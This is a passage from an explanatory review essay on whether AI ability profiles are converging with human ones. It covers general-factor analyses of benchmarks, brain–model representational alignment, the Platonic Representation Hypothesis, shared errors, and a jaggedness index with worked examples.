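| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 82% by three factors together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% by a general factor |
| Epoch AI | models with at least 8 scores | tests dating from 2023 or later | about 50% by the first component |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% by one factor |
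| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% by the first component |

The three factors in the first row conflict with the others less than they seem to. They were correlated with each other, at 0.22 to 0.51, so there could be a general factor above them, as there is above the broad abilities in standard theories of human intelligence. The sample was also small for the method, and the model did not fit the data very well. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflicting results partly to sets of tests that are not diverse enough. Psychologists took decades to assemble a set that covers most aspects of human intelligence, and a suitable set for AI may look different.

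A narrow choice of tests may also explain why the factor looks stronger in models than in people. Ilić and Gignac had no tests of spatial ability, which is an important part of human intelligence tests, and their three measures of specialist knowledge correlated with one another almost perfectly. Their tests were also much more reliable than tests given to people, because several had over a thousand questions and a model doesn't get tired. When they looked only at tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation fell to 0.63, still higher than in people.

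### One ability or one budget?

Models differ from one another far more than people do. The smallest in Ilić and Gignac's sample had around 100 million parameters and the largest had over 200 billion. This variation alone could produce a general factor. Big cities, for example, have more dentists, cinemas and bus drivers than small ones, so a statistician comparing cities would find a strong general factor. That factor would mostly reflect population, not a connection between dentistry and bus driving.

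Size accounts for part of the general factor in models. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the number of parameters correlated with general ability at 0.54, and most of the gain came below about 10 billion parameters. Burnell and colleagues found that larger models did better on all three of their factors, but size correlated more strongly with comprehension (0.70) than with reasoning (0.51) or text prediction (0.49).

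Release date also matters, because newer models are better at almost everything. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives a median correlation of 0.73 between tests, and warns that mixing old and new models raises the figure. One test includes models from GPT-2 (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

Krakauer tried to correct for this. For each test, he calculated how fast scores had risen and kept only each model's distance above or below that trend. The first component then explained 77% of the variance instead of 90%, so steady progress accounts for only some of the factor. But his correction does not remove differences in size or budget, because companies release large and small models in the same month.

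He also compared two generations of models. The first component explained 92% of the variance among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven from the following six months. He thinks the figure fell because laboratories were moving away from a common recipe of ever larger networks and towards different specialities. With seven models in each group, one or two unusual ones could have produced much of the change.

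Another of his arguments for growing specialisation is weaker. After removing the general factor, he found that what remained of the five scores was mostly negatively correlated, with an average correlation of −0.24. He concludes that models gain some abilities at the expense of others, but his method makes this result almost inevitable even without a trade-off. Removing the general factor forces each model's five remainders to sum to roughly zero, and five quantities that sum to exactly zero and vary equally must have an average correlation of −0.25.

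Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, a single ability controls how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it improves the model at everything. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, but customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay for all that work at once. Test scores would look much the same in both worlds.

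There is some evidence for each. Models trained only to predict text from the web overtook many programs that engineers had built for particular language tasks, which fits the deep world. On the other side, Epoch AI's second component, which was only borderline significant, separated models that were good at long computer tasks from models that were good at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models at the "computer tasks" end were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and GPT-5 was at the opposite end. Anthropic had concentrated on coding, and this had not made its models exceptional at mathematics. Burnell and colleagues found something similar in older models, where training to follow instructions went with better reasoning but worse text prediction. AI companies also pay for specialised training data in one industry after another, which suggests that improvement in one area does not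 spread to all the others.

The most likely answer is a mixture, which these findings don't rule out. Learning clearly carries over between some tasks, but probably not enough for developers to ignore the other tasks.

### A shared factor with different profiles

Even a completely general ability in machines would not make their profile of abilities resemble the human one. In this invented example, three people and three machines each have scores for two abilities:

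| | Mathematics | Judging a scene |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 20 | 80 |
| Second person | 30 | 85 |
| Third person | 40 | 90 |
| First machine | 70 | 30 |
| Second machine | 80 | 40 |
| Third machine | 90 | 50 |

Among the people, those who are better at mathematics are also better at judging scenes, with a correlation of 1. The same is true among the machines. A single factor explains all the variance within each group, yet the people are much better than the machines at judging scenes and much worse at mathematics. Across all six, the correlation is −0.83.

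A correlation depends only on how far each member of a group is from the group's average. Adding 45 points to every machine's score for judging scenes would raise the machines' average to the people's, but it would not change the correlations among their scores. The first step in finding a general factor sets the mean of every test to zero, which removes the averages that make up a typical profile.

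In a simple version of the theory, a mind's score on test *j* is

scoreⱼ = aⱼ + bⱼg + eⱼ

where *g* is the mind's general ability, *a*ⱼ is the expected score when *g* is zero, *b*ⱼ is how much the test benefits from general ability, and *e*ⱼ is whatever else affects the score. A general factor in a group shows that the *b*'s are positive for that group. For people and machines to have similar profiles, both the *a*'s and the *b*'s would have to be similar in the two groups. Psychologists check for this, under the name of measurement invariance, before they use a test to compare groups of people.

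Pika and colleagues describe a study by Esther Herrmann and others in which two-and-a-half-year-old children and chimpanzees did about equally well on problems about the physical world, such as those involving space and quantities. The children did much better than chimpanzees or orang-utans on social problems, such as learning from others. This suggests that children don't simply have more of the same general ability than apes do. If closely related species can differ in this way even though each has a general factor, so can people and language models.

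The same problem appears when researchers put people and models on one scale. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) tried to extend Epoch AI's index to include human scores. Most people do almost perfectly on visual puzzles like those in ARC-AGI, the series that includes ARC-AGI-3, but are near chance on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Many models show the opposite pattern. On the hardest part of GPQA, skilled people without specialist training score 22%, experts 81% and the best model in the data 95%. A single number cannot rank people above models on one test and below them on another. The Lab's one-dimensional version had to leave out eight tests that people find easy. The four-dimensional version could include them, and it predicted missing scores much better.

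The result is tentative, partly because the researchers had scores for only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and test. They had to add assumptions, for instance that an expert is at least as good as a non-expert at everything. Four of their ten runs also placed the human groups differently. They finished in August 2026, just before GPT-6 Astra came out, so the human lead on puzzles may have shrunk since. But the raw scores alone show the reversal, so more than one dimension is still needed.

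A general factor also describes a group, not any one mind, so adding very weak models to a sample can strengthen the factor without changing the other models. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) proposes a measure that avoids this problem by using how one mind's successes are spread over easy and hard tasks. Suppose two systems each solve 50 tasks out of 100. One solves the 50 easiest, and the other solves 25 easy ones and 25 hard ones. They are equally capable, but the first is more general because it can do everything up to a certain level of difficulty. This is closer to what people usually mean by "general". The measure still requires a way to rank tasks by difficulty, and a ranking based on how often people fail will tend to make people look general and machines look erratic.

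A strong general factor would affect how machines improve more than whether they come to resemble people. In the table, each machine is 10 points better than the one before it at both abilities. If later machines kept improving at judging scenes at that rate, they would pass the average person after four more steps. They would then be ahead at both abilities, having reached the top of the mathematics scale long before. Developers in a deep world could expect this as a side effect of making better models, while in a contingent world it would happen only if somebody kept paying to improve how machines judge scenes.

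## Do brains and machines come to represent the world alike?

A general factor is a pattern in test scores. Very different inner workings can produce similar scores, so researchers also study those workings directly. When someone sees a cat, neurons in their visual cortex become more or less active, and when a network processes a photograph of the cat, its units take on different numerical values. Each pattern of activity is a representation of the cat. If evolution and gradient descent repeatedly produced the same representations, the argument from shared problems would be much stronger.

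### How to compare a brain with a network

No unit in a network corresponds to a particular neuron, so researchers cannot simply pair them up. They can, however, try to predict one from the other. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* follows a common procedure, using recordings from macaque monkeys:

1. Show a monkey a set of images and record how strongly an electrode in its visual cortex responds to each.
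2. Run the same images through a network and record the activity of one layer.
3. Find the weighted sum of the layer's units that best reproduces the electrode's responses.
4. Use those weights to predict the responses to images left out of step 3, and correlate the predictions with the recordings.
5. Correct for noise, since a neuron's response to the same image varies from one showing to the next.

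The best layer predicted activity in inferotemporal cortex (IT), a late stage of visual processing that helps the animal recognise objects, with a corrected correlation of 0.88. Late layers predicted IT better than early ones, while early layers were better at predicting V4, an earlier stage.

Researchers often estimate the noise in human brain data by predicting one person's brain activity from other people's. If that prediction reaches a correlation of 0.5, a network whose predictions reach 0.4 gets a corrected score of 0.8 (0.4 divided by 0.5).

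The third step makes high scores easier to get than they look. A layer may have a thousand units, and the fitting can ignore 900 that have nothing to do with the brain. A good prediction means that the layer contains some brain-like information, but it could contain a great deal else. To test how far such fits can be trusted, *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million human judgements about which of several pictures was the odd one out. It then used each model to generate artificial judgements, and found that a different model sometimes fitted them better than the one that had produced them.

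Another approach avoids fitting by asking whether two systems treat the same items as similar. In representational similarity analysis (RSA), researchers measure the distance between every pair of items within each system and then correlate the two lists of distances. Here is an invented example:

| Pair | Distance in system A | Distance in system B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 1 | 4 |
| Cat and bus | 8 | 5 |
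| Dog and bus | 9 | 6 |

The two systems rank the pairs in the same order, so their rank correlation is a perfect 1. They also agree on every item's nearest neighbour. But system A barely distinguishes a cat from a dog, while in system B a dog is almost as different from a cat as a bus is. Whether the two represent the world alike depends on whether a measure includes the sizes of these differences or only their order, and much of the recent dispute is about what to measure.

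### Better vision, then less brain-like vision

In 2014, Daniel Yamins and colleagues compared how well many networks recognised objects with how well they predicted activity in the IT cortex of monkeys. Networks that were better at recognition tended to predict this activity better. The best network accounted for about half of the variation in IT that was not noise, although nobody had fitted its internal parameters to brain recordings. Optimising for accuracy alone had also produced something brain-like, which is what one would expect if object recognition has few good solutions.

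The pattern did not last. In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023), Drew Linsley and colleagues reported from three separate experiments that, among newer, more accurate networks, those with higher accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, predicted IT less well. The networks had come to rely on different visual features from those IT encodes. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) makes the same case more broadly.

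A likely reason is that brain-like features are one good way of recognising objects but not the only one. A weak network improves by finding them, but a strong network, trained on far more labelled photographs than any monkey will ever see, can improve further by finding patterns that monkeys never needed. This would fit the earlier point that looser limits allow more solutions.

Linsley and colleagues also found a way to undo the trade-off. They added a training signal that rewards a network for relying on the parts of a picture that people find informative, which made the networks both accurate and better at predicting activity in IT. Networks can therefore be accurate without becoming less like the brain, though improving accuracy alone no longer makes them more like it.

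### Language models and the brain

Serious comparisons of how brains and machines process language began around 2020. An influential 2021 study by Martin Schrimpf and colleagues found that models trained to predict the next word also predicted people's brain activity while they read or listened. Later work has confirmed some of this resemblance but discounted a good deal of it.

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, tested eight language models at 34 points each during training. They used five sets of brain recordings and focused on the language network, a group of regions, mostly on the left side of the brain, that respond much more strongly to sentences than to lists of meaningless words. The models' ability to predict this activity rose sharply to a peak at around 8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), then levelled off, though training continued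 to about 300 billion. Larger models predicted this activity no better than small ones when the team used the same number of units from each.

What the models were learning at the time helps to explain the plateau. Their match with the brain followed their command of grammar, which they acquired early, more closely than their knowledge of the world or their reasoning, which kept improving long after the match had stopped rising. This makes sense if the language network deals mainly with the form of language. The plateau is also weak evidence about whether models reason like people, because people reason largely with other parts of the brain.

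AlKhamissi and his co-workers found signs that models and people diverge in how they process language. They compared the probability a model gave each word with how long 180 people took to read it. Early in training, models that got better at matching reading times also got better at predicting brain activity. This link faded after about 2 billion tokens, and in larger models it eventually reversed. The team thinks that models which predict words better than people can are learning regularities that people do not use.

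Some of the apparent resemblance comes from the way researchers test for it. Brain activity changes slowly, so a scan looks much like the one taken just before it. If researchers shuffle their scans before splitting them into training and test sets, near-copies end up in both. *Open reviews* (2025) explains this problem in connection with Schrimpf's study. In *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, Nima Hadidi, Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues re-examined three widely used datasets and concluded that such shuffling had produced influential but false findings. They also found that very simple information, mainly how fast words arrived and where they came in the text, predicted brain activity about as well as trained language models did.

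As a precaution, AlKhamissi and colleagues tested on entirely different stories or topics, which halved the raw scores on one dataset. Even then, untrained models scored about half as high as trained ones. The researchers attribute this to how the models' design combines information from successive words. However, Hadidi and colleagues found that the simple signals fully explained untrained models' scores on the datasets they examined, so the result may have little to do with language.

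Other findings suggest that the resemblance is partly real. Parra (2026), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, found that the correlations between language models and brain scans persisted when he compressed the data and used different measures of similarity. Raugel and d'Ascoli (2025), in *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, used brain recordings of people listening to ten hours of an audiobook. The early layers of language models best matched the brain's first responses to a word, and deeper layers matched later ones. Models with a quite different architecture showed the same pattern. Brains and language models therefore seem to process sentences in roughly similar stages, at least with ordinary prose.

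### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the bolder claim that all sufficiently capable networks are heading towards the same representation, whatever they learn from. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. According to the hypothesis, photographs and sentences are like different shadows of the same world, and a network that gets good enough at modelling either will end up modelling that world.

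They suggest three causes. A network that has to do many tasks has fewer workable representations to choose from, which is close to the contravariance principle. Larger networks can represent more functions, so they are more likely to find the best solution if there is one. And networks have a bias towards simple solutions, which should lead even very large ones to the same solution.

The mathematical part of their argument concerns an idealised world. Some networks learn by working out which things occur together. The similarity that such a network assigns to two things *a* and *b* should approach, apart from a constant,

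log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

Suppose dogs appear in 10% of scenes, leads in 5% and both in 2%. If dogs and leads were unrelated, they would appear together in 0.5% of scenes. The actual rate is 4 times that, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. A network that learned from photographs and one that learned from descriptions would both arrive at this figure, provided that every scene had exactly one photograph and one description and neither left anything out.

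Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real descriptions leave out nearly everything about what they describe. They ask whether language can convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and how a picture could express a belief in freedom of speech. They also point out that people choose which networks to build and often want them to resemble human thinking, so networks could become more humanlike even if other kinds of intelligence were possible.

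In their main experiment, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model treated as most similar. They did the same for the captions with a language model, then counted how many of the ten matched. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was 0.16 out of 1, meaning that fewer than two of the ten neighbours matched on average. Chance would give about 0.01, so the agreement was real, but the researchers left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 was noise or a major difference. They also compared 78 vision models and found that the most capable ones represented pictures more alike.

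Neither result compares a machine with a person. For that comparison, Huh and colleagues rely mostly on earlier work, including the 2014 finding about visual cortex. They also revisited an experiment on colour. Models that learned only which colour words occur together in text, or which colours occur together in images, arranged the colours roughly as people perceive them.

### What later tests found

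*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some of the measured similarity between large models comes from their size. By some measures, two unrelated representations look more alike as their number of units grows, if the number of test items stays the same. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. A deeper model has more layers and so more chances at a high score, just as the highest of ten dice averages 5.8 while a single die averages 3.5.

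Their remedy is to shuffle the captions many times, so that they no longer belong to the pictures, and to repeat the whole comparison each time. Let τ be a score that these shuffled comparisons seldom exceed, usually the 95th percentile. The corrected score is

(observed score − τ) / (maximum score − τ)

or zero if the observed score is below τ. If the observed score is 0.40, the threshold is 0.30 and the maximum is 1, the corrected score is only about 0.14.

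Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between a language model's ability and its resemblance to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 when resemblance was measured with CKA, a common measure of overall similarity. The correlation stayed near 0.85 when resemblance was measured by matching nearest neighbours. Models increasingly agree on which items are close together, but not on how close, rather like systems A and B in the invented table.

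Even the agreement about neighbours may be quite crude. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Back into Plato's Cave* that a set of 1,024 pictures contains few close matches for any of them. Two models may both match a car with the only other car in the set. With millions of pictures, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make in any pose. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the set to 15 million, the agreement score between vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets.

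*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that this collapse is at least partly an effect of scale, because the ten nearest items in a larger set lie much closer to the original, which makes the test harder. Koepke and colleagues would not dispute that it is harder. When they counted the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten, the score hardly changed as the set grew. But scores for pairs of models of the same kind stayed stable on the harder test, which suggests that the test is fair and that vision and language models do organise fine details differently.

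Koepke and colleagues also gave the language models much longer descriptions, in case short captions were limiting their agreement with vision models. Agreement improved up to 100 to 250 words and then levelled off. On one measure of overall layout, it reached only 51% to 58% of the agreement between different vision models. The researchers compare the two kinds of model to animals with different senses, such as a tick that senses gradients of heat and a bat that senses echoes.

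Researchers also disagree about whether the trend continues in newer models. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that among the strongest recent ones, better scores on reasoning and knowledge tests no longer came with greater resemblance to vision models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that the answer depends on the captions used in the comparison. With detailed, accurate captions written by people, a model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, correlated at 0.66 with its resemblance to a vision model. With short, noisy Wikipedia captions, the correlation was 0.46. Scores on a school mathematics test did not correlate significantly with resemblance, even with good captions, which suggests that any convergence concerns knowledge of the visible world rather than general ability.

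Converting the scores to matches among the ten nearest neighbours makes them easier to compare:

| Comparison | Average matches out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Chance, with 1,024 items | 0.1 |
| Huh and colleagues: best vision and language pair | 1.6 |
| Koepke and colleagues: vision and language, 1,024 items | 1.4 |
| Koepke and colleagues: vision and language, 15 million items | 0.1 |
| Herbst and colleagues: vision and language, good captions | just over 3 |
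| Herbst and colleagues: two models of the same kind | about 5 |

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) separates four claims that the original hypothesis combines: that different models share some structure, that they share more of it over time, that the structure is accurate, and that it captures the fundamental nature of reality. The evidence for the first claim is strong. The second holds for some models and measures. These experiments barely test the last two.

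*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains that if the hypothesis is right and brains share the ideal representation too, then larger models, models trained on more tasks and models that handle both text and images should all match brains better. The recent findings on accuracy in vision and on size in language count against a simple version of this prediction. Networks could be becoming more similar to each other but less similar to people.

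### Do people and networks make the same mistakes?

Errors bear more directly on ability profiles than representations do, because they show where each kind of mind is weak. Two systems with the same accuracy may still fail on different items. In 2020, Robert Geirhos and colleagues therefore proposed a measure that asks whether two observers get the same images right and wrong more often than their accuracy alone would lead one to expect:

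κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose a person and a network each get 80 out of 100 images right. If their errors are unrelated, we expect both to be right on 64 images and both wrong on 4, which is 68% agreement. If they share 12 of their 20 errors, they agree on 84 images, and κ is 0.16/0.32, or 0.5. This measure is 0 when their errors overlap no more than expected by chance, and 1 when they fail on exactly the same images.

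Geirhos and his co-workers found that image-recognition networks with a wide range of designs made very similar errors to one another, but that these errors overlapped with people's only slightly more than expected by chance. One of the networks was then the leading model of the primate visual system. Although it predicted brain activity well, its errors were much more like an ordinary network's than a person's.

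One reason is that people and networks pay attention to different things. In an earlier experiment, Geirhos's team made pictures with the shape of one thing and the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When people named one of the two, they chose the shape about 96% of the time. A standard network trained on ImageNet chose the shape 22% of the time. Training can change this. A much larger vision model that Google built in 2023 chose the shape 87% of the time.

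In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues published a larger study that used more than 85,000 human responses. By then, the best networks matched or beat people on most sets of distorted pictures, such as blurred or noisy ones, where earlier networks had failed badly. Their errors were still unlike human ones, though networks trained on far more images were often somewhat closer.

Language models also share errors. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues examined more than 350 models and found that, on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a four-option question, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Shashwat Goel and colleagues also found in 2025 that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become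 more capable.

This convergence among machines does not imply convergence with people. Companies train their models on much the same text by much the same methods, so one would expect the models to have similar weaknesses whether or not people had the same ones. These shared weaknesses do make it less likely that a person could cover for one model's blind spot by consulting another model.

### Patterns that people do not see

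Adversarial examples, pictures subtly altered so that classifiers give them absurd labels, are the clearest case of errors that machines share and people do not. An alteration designed for one network often causes errors in others, which would have no obvious explanation if the errors were random.

Ilyas and colleagues (2019), cited by Chilson and Schwitzgebel, call a feature useful if it is correlated with the correct label, and robust if it stays correlated after any small change to the image. A cat's ears are both useful and robust. But an image may also contain faint patterns that are useful but not robust, and a network trained only for accuracy will use those too.

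To test this, they took ordinary pictures and altered each one slightly until a trained network gave it a different, randomly chosen label. Then they replaced the correct labels with the network's. To a person, the pictures still looked like clear photographs, but the labels made no sense, with some dogs labelled as cats. They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on normal pictures with correct labels. It got about 63% right in a test with ten categories, where guessing would give 10%. A network trained on the original pictures got about 95%.

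The new network had not been trained on any sensibly labelled pictures of animals, so it must have learned from the faint patterns, which must also occur in real pictures of cats.

Images altered to fool networks can also influence people. In 2018, Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues showed people such images for less than a tenth of a second, and the alterations shifted their answers towards the networks' mistakes. Given more time, people can look again. But the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues still shows that a machine can share a person's ability to recognise cats while relying on something quite different and having a weakness the person lacks.

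### Why similar representations may not mean similar abilities

People may have caused some of the similarity. They choose what to photograph, put the interesting thing in the middle and write captions about what they noticed. A network trained on such pictures inherits some of these choices, just as language models inherit human habits from text. According to its title, *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026) finds that how well language models match brains depends on their training data, not on the structural type of a language. If so, the match is weaker evidence that there is only one good way to process language. A better test would use a network that learned to see or communicate without anything people had selected or written, but that would be difficult to arrange.

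Two systems can also resemble each other because they share a shortcut. If every wolf in a collection of photographs stands in snow, a network trained on them may respond to the snow instead of the wolf, and so may a second network trained on them. Comparing the two networks' activity would reveal a close match but not what either had learned to detect. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues more generally that correlations alone cannot settle what a representation is about, and suggests studying how a system uses its representations in tasks.

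Some evidence suggests that brain-like representations contribute to ability. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* describes language models that researchers trained to predict brain activity badly while keeping them good at predicting text. On more than 200 language tasks, these models did substantially worse than comparable models without that training. This is what one would expect if some brain-like features are useful for understanding language, though the added training might have damaged useful information that has no special connection with the brain.

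The connection is much looser for reasoning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, and found that they represented their inputs in similar ways but disagreed in their reasoning. It also reports that untrained models were more alike (a CKA score of 0.864) than trained ones (0.612), and concludes that learning drives models apart. That second finding is doubtful because it relies on raw CKA scores, and Gröger and colleagues found that raw scores of this kind are inflated. AlKhamissi and colleagues had also rejected CKA for brain comparisons, after it gave random strings of tokens about the same score as real sentences.

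The first finding has a parallel in animals. *Convergence Without Understanding* points out that the early visual cortex of very different mammals contains similar cells that detect edges and their orientation, because they all see a world full of edges. The systems that use this information to plan and act differ greatly from species to species.

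## Is the unevenness of AI abilities shrinking?

If AI systems are moving towards the human ability profile, their largest leads over people and their largest deficits should both be shrinking, and jaggedness would then fall from one generation of models to the next. But jaggedness could also fall without convergence, because a machine that was ahead of people by the same wide margin at everything would not be jagged.

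In a 2023 study, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave realistic work to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some with access to GPT-4 and some without. On 18 product-development tasks, the consultants with GPT-4 completed 12% more tasks and worked 25% faster than those without it. On a business case that looked no harder, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes the same unevenness as users experience it, when a model gives a crisp, correct answer to one prompt and a confident wrong answer to another that looks similar.

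The experimenters had picked the business case because they expected GPT-4 to get it wrong. They showed that such tasks existed and that GPT-4 could mislead people on them, but not how common the tasks were. GPT-4 is also long out of date. To find out whether jaggedness is shrinking, researchers need a way to measure it across many abilities and several generations of models.

### An index of jaggedness

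A score out of 15 in mathematics and a percentage on a picture test are not directly comparable. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, solve this by using the spread of human scores as a common scale. Their index takes three steps:

1. For each task, subtract the human average μ from the model's score *x* and divide by the human standard deviation σ. The result, z = (x − μ)/σ, is the model's lead in human standard deviations.
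2. Clip the leads, so that anything above 3 counts as 3 and anything below −3 counts as −3. This stops one extreme score from dominating the result.
3. Calculate the standard deviation of the clipped leads.

In symbols, with *N* tasks, clipped leads z′ᵢ and their mean z̄′, the index is

J = √[(1/N) Σᵢ (z′ᵢ − z̄′)²]

The index runs from 0 to 3. A model with an index of 0 may be better or worse than people, but by the same amount at every task.

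Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with two of Google's models and two tests. On AIME 2025, an American school mathematics competition marked out of 15, human entrants averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, which is (13.20 − 6.24)/3.5, or 1.99, standard deviations above the human average. On the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8, and the model scored 41%, which is 1.02 standard deviations below the human average.

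| | Mathematics | Visual reasoning | Mean lead | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, the index is half the distance between the two leads. It fell because Gemini 3 Pro improved much more at visual puzzles than at mathematics. (The mean lead and the index play the parts of *L* and *s* in the earlier model of lead and scatter, and their ratio rose from 0.3 to 1.5.)

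Two tasks are too few to prove much, and Morris and colleagues offer the figures only to show how the calculation works. The tasks also use different human groups, since people who enter AIME are unusually good at mathematics, while the puzzle scores come from a more ordinary sample. Ordinary adults would score so low on AIME that both models would probably reach the limit of 3 on that task. The indices would then be about 2.0 and 1.3, so both models would look more jagged than in the table.

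The tests' maximum scores also distort the index. A model that answered every question correctly would lead by 2.50 in mathematics but only 1.57 on the puzzles, because the scores can't go any higher. Its index would be 0.47, so it would look uneven although neither test had revealed a weakness. Clipping can have the opposite effect, making a system far above people at everything look perfectly even. If a machine led people by 4 standard deviations at one task, 10 at another and 40 at a third, clipping would reduce all three leads to 3 and the index would be 0.

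Clipping can even reverse the direction of a trend. If a machine's lead in mathematics grows from 2 to 8 while its lead in vision goes from −2 to 0, its index rises from 2 to 4 without clipping but falls from 2 to 1.5 with it. Whether the machine has become more or less jagged depends on whether a huge lead counts for more than a large one. Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, thinks that the gap between the best and worst performance of AI is growing, because the best keeps rising while the worst remains well below the human level. Most published tests have a maximum score, so they tend to hide such growth.

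### Profiles across many abilities

IQ tests provide the human averages and standard deviations that the index needs. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, now a few generations old, on adapted parts of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, the IQ test psychologists use most. The average person scores 100, and the standard deviation is 15. GPT-4o scored 141 for verbal comprehension and 150 for working memory, but 58 for perceptual reasoning, which is worse than 99% of people. Those scores give a jaggedness index of 2.7, and the maximum for three scores is 2.8. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 81 for perceptual reasoning, has an index of 2.0.

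The working memory scores overstate the models' ability. A person hears a string of digits once and has to repeat it from memory, whereas a language model can refer back to the digits in its prompt, much like a person reading them off a page.

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues then wrote nine harder tests and gave them to six successive Gemini models. Three of those models show the trend:

| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
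|---|---|---|---|
| Defining rare words | 96% | 98% | 99% |
| Balancing scales, described in words | 46% | 90% | 97% |
| Balancing scales, shown in a picture | 31% | 69% | 97% |
| Completing a visual pattern | 29% | 62% | 80% |
| Noticing what is missing from a picture | 53% | 63% | 80% |
| Gap between best and worst of all nine tests | 67 points | 38 points | 20 points |

The researchers conclude that the models have an architectural bias towards language, and that making them larger may not be enough to correct it. Their strongest evidence is the pair of tests with scales, which pose the same kind of algebra problem in words and in pictures. The models learned to solve the verbal version first. But the latest figures look more like a delay than a permanent limit. The gap had almost closed by Gemini 3.0 Flash, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did equally well on both versions. Even the ability to notice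 missing objects, which improved most slowly, rose from 53% to 80%.

However, these results do not show that jaggedness relative to people has fallen by two thirds. Gemini 3.1 Pro got everything right on four of the nine tests, so its scores there could not rise any further while its weaker scores caught up. The new tests also lack human averages, so nobody can calculate a jaggedness index from them. And because the tests are short, their scores are imprecise. With 49 questions, the 95% interval around the score for missing objects runs from 65% to 90%.

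A broader profile suggests the opposite. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as broad and skilled as a well-educated adult's. It divides human cognition into ten abilities, following a theory psychologists developed from a century of test results, and allots 10 points to each.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
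| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total more than doubled, but the standard deviation across the ten abilities rose slightly, from 2.7 points to 3.1. GPT-5 got full marks in two abilities but still got zero in another.

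These results are less contradictory than they seem, because on any scale with a maximum, unevenness has to rise as a system gains its first abilities and fall as it fills in the last ones. A system that scores zero on everything is perfectly even, and so is one with full marks. GPT-4 and GPT-5 may have been in the rising phase, while the Gemini models had nearly reached the top of an easier set of tests. A fall near the maximum is good evidence that the machine is losing its weaknesses, but much weaker evidence of how far it is ahead of people in other areas, because Hendrycks and colleagues would give a superhuman mathematician the same 10 points as an educated adult who had mastered the tested material.

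The amount of unevenness also depends on how finely one divides the abilities. GPT-5 has 4 points for working memory, which looks like a moderate weakness. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) breaks this score down into 100% for text, 50% for combining different senses, 25% for images and 0% for sound. Dividing the same ability differently could make GPT-5 look fully competent or completely incapable.

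### How long do weaknesses last?

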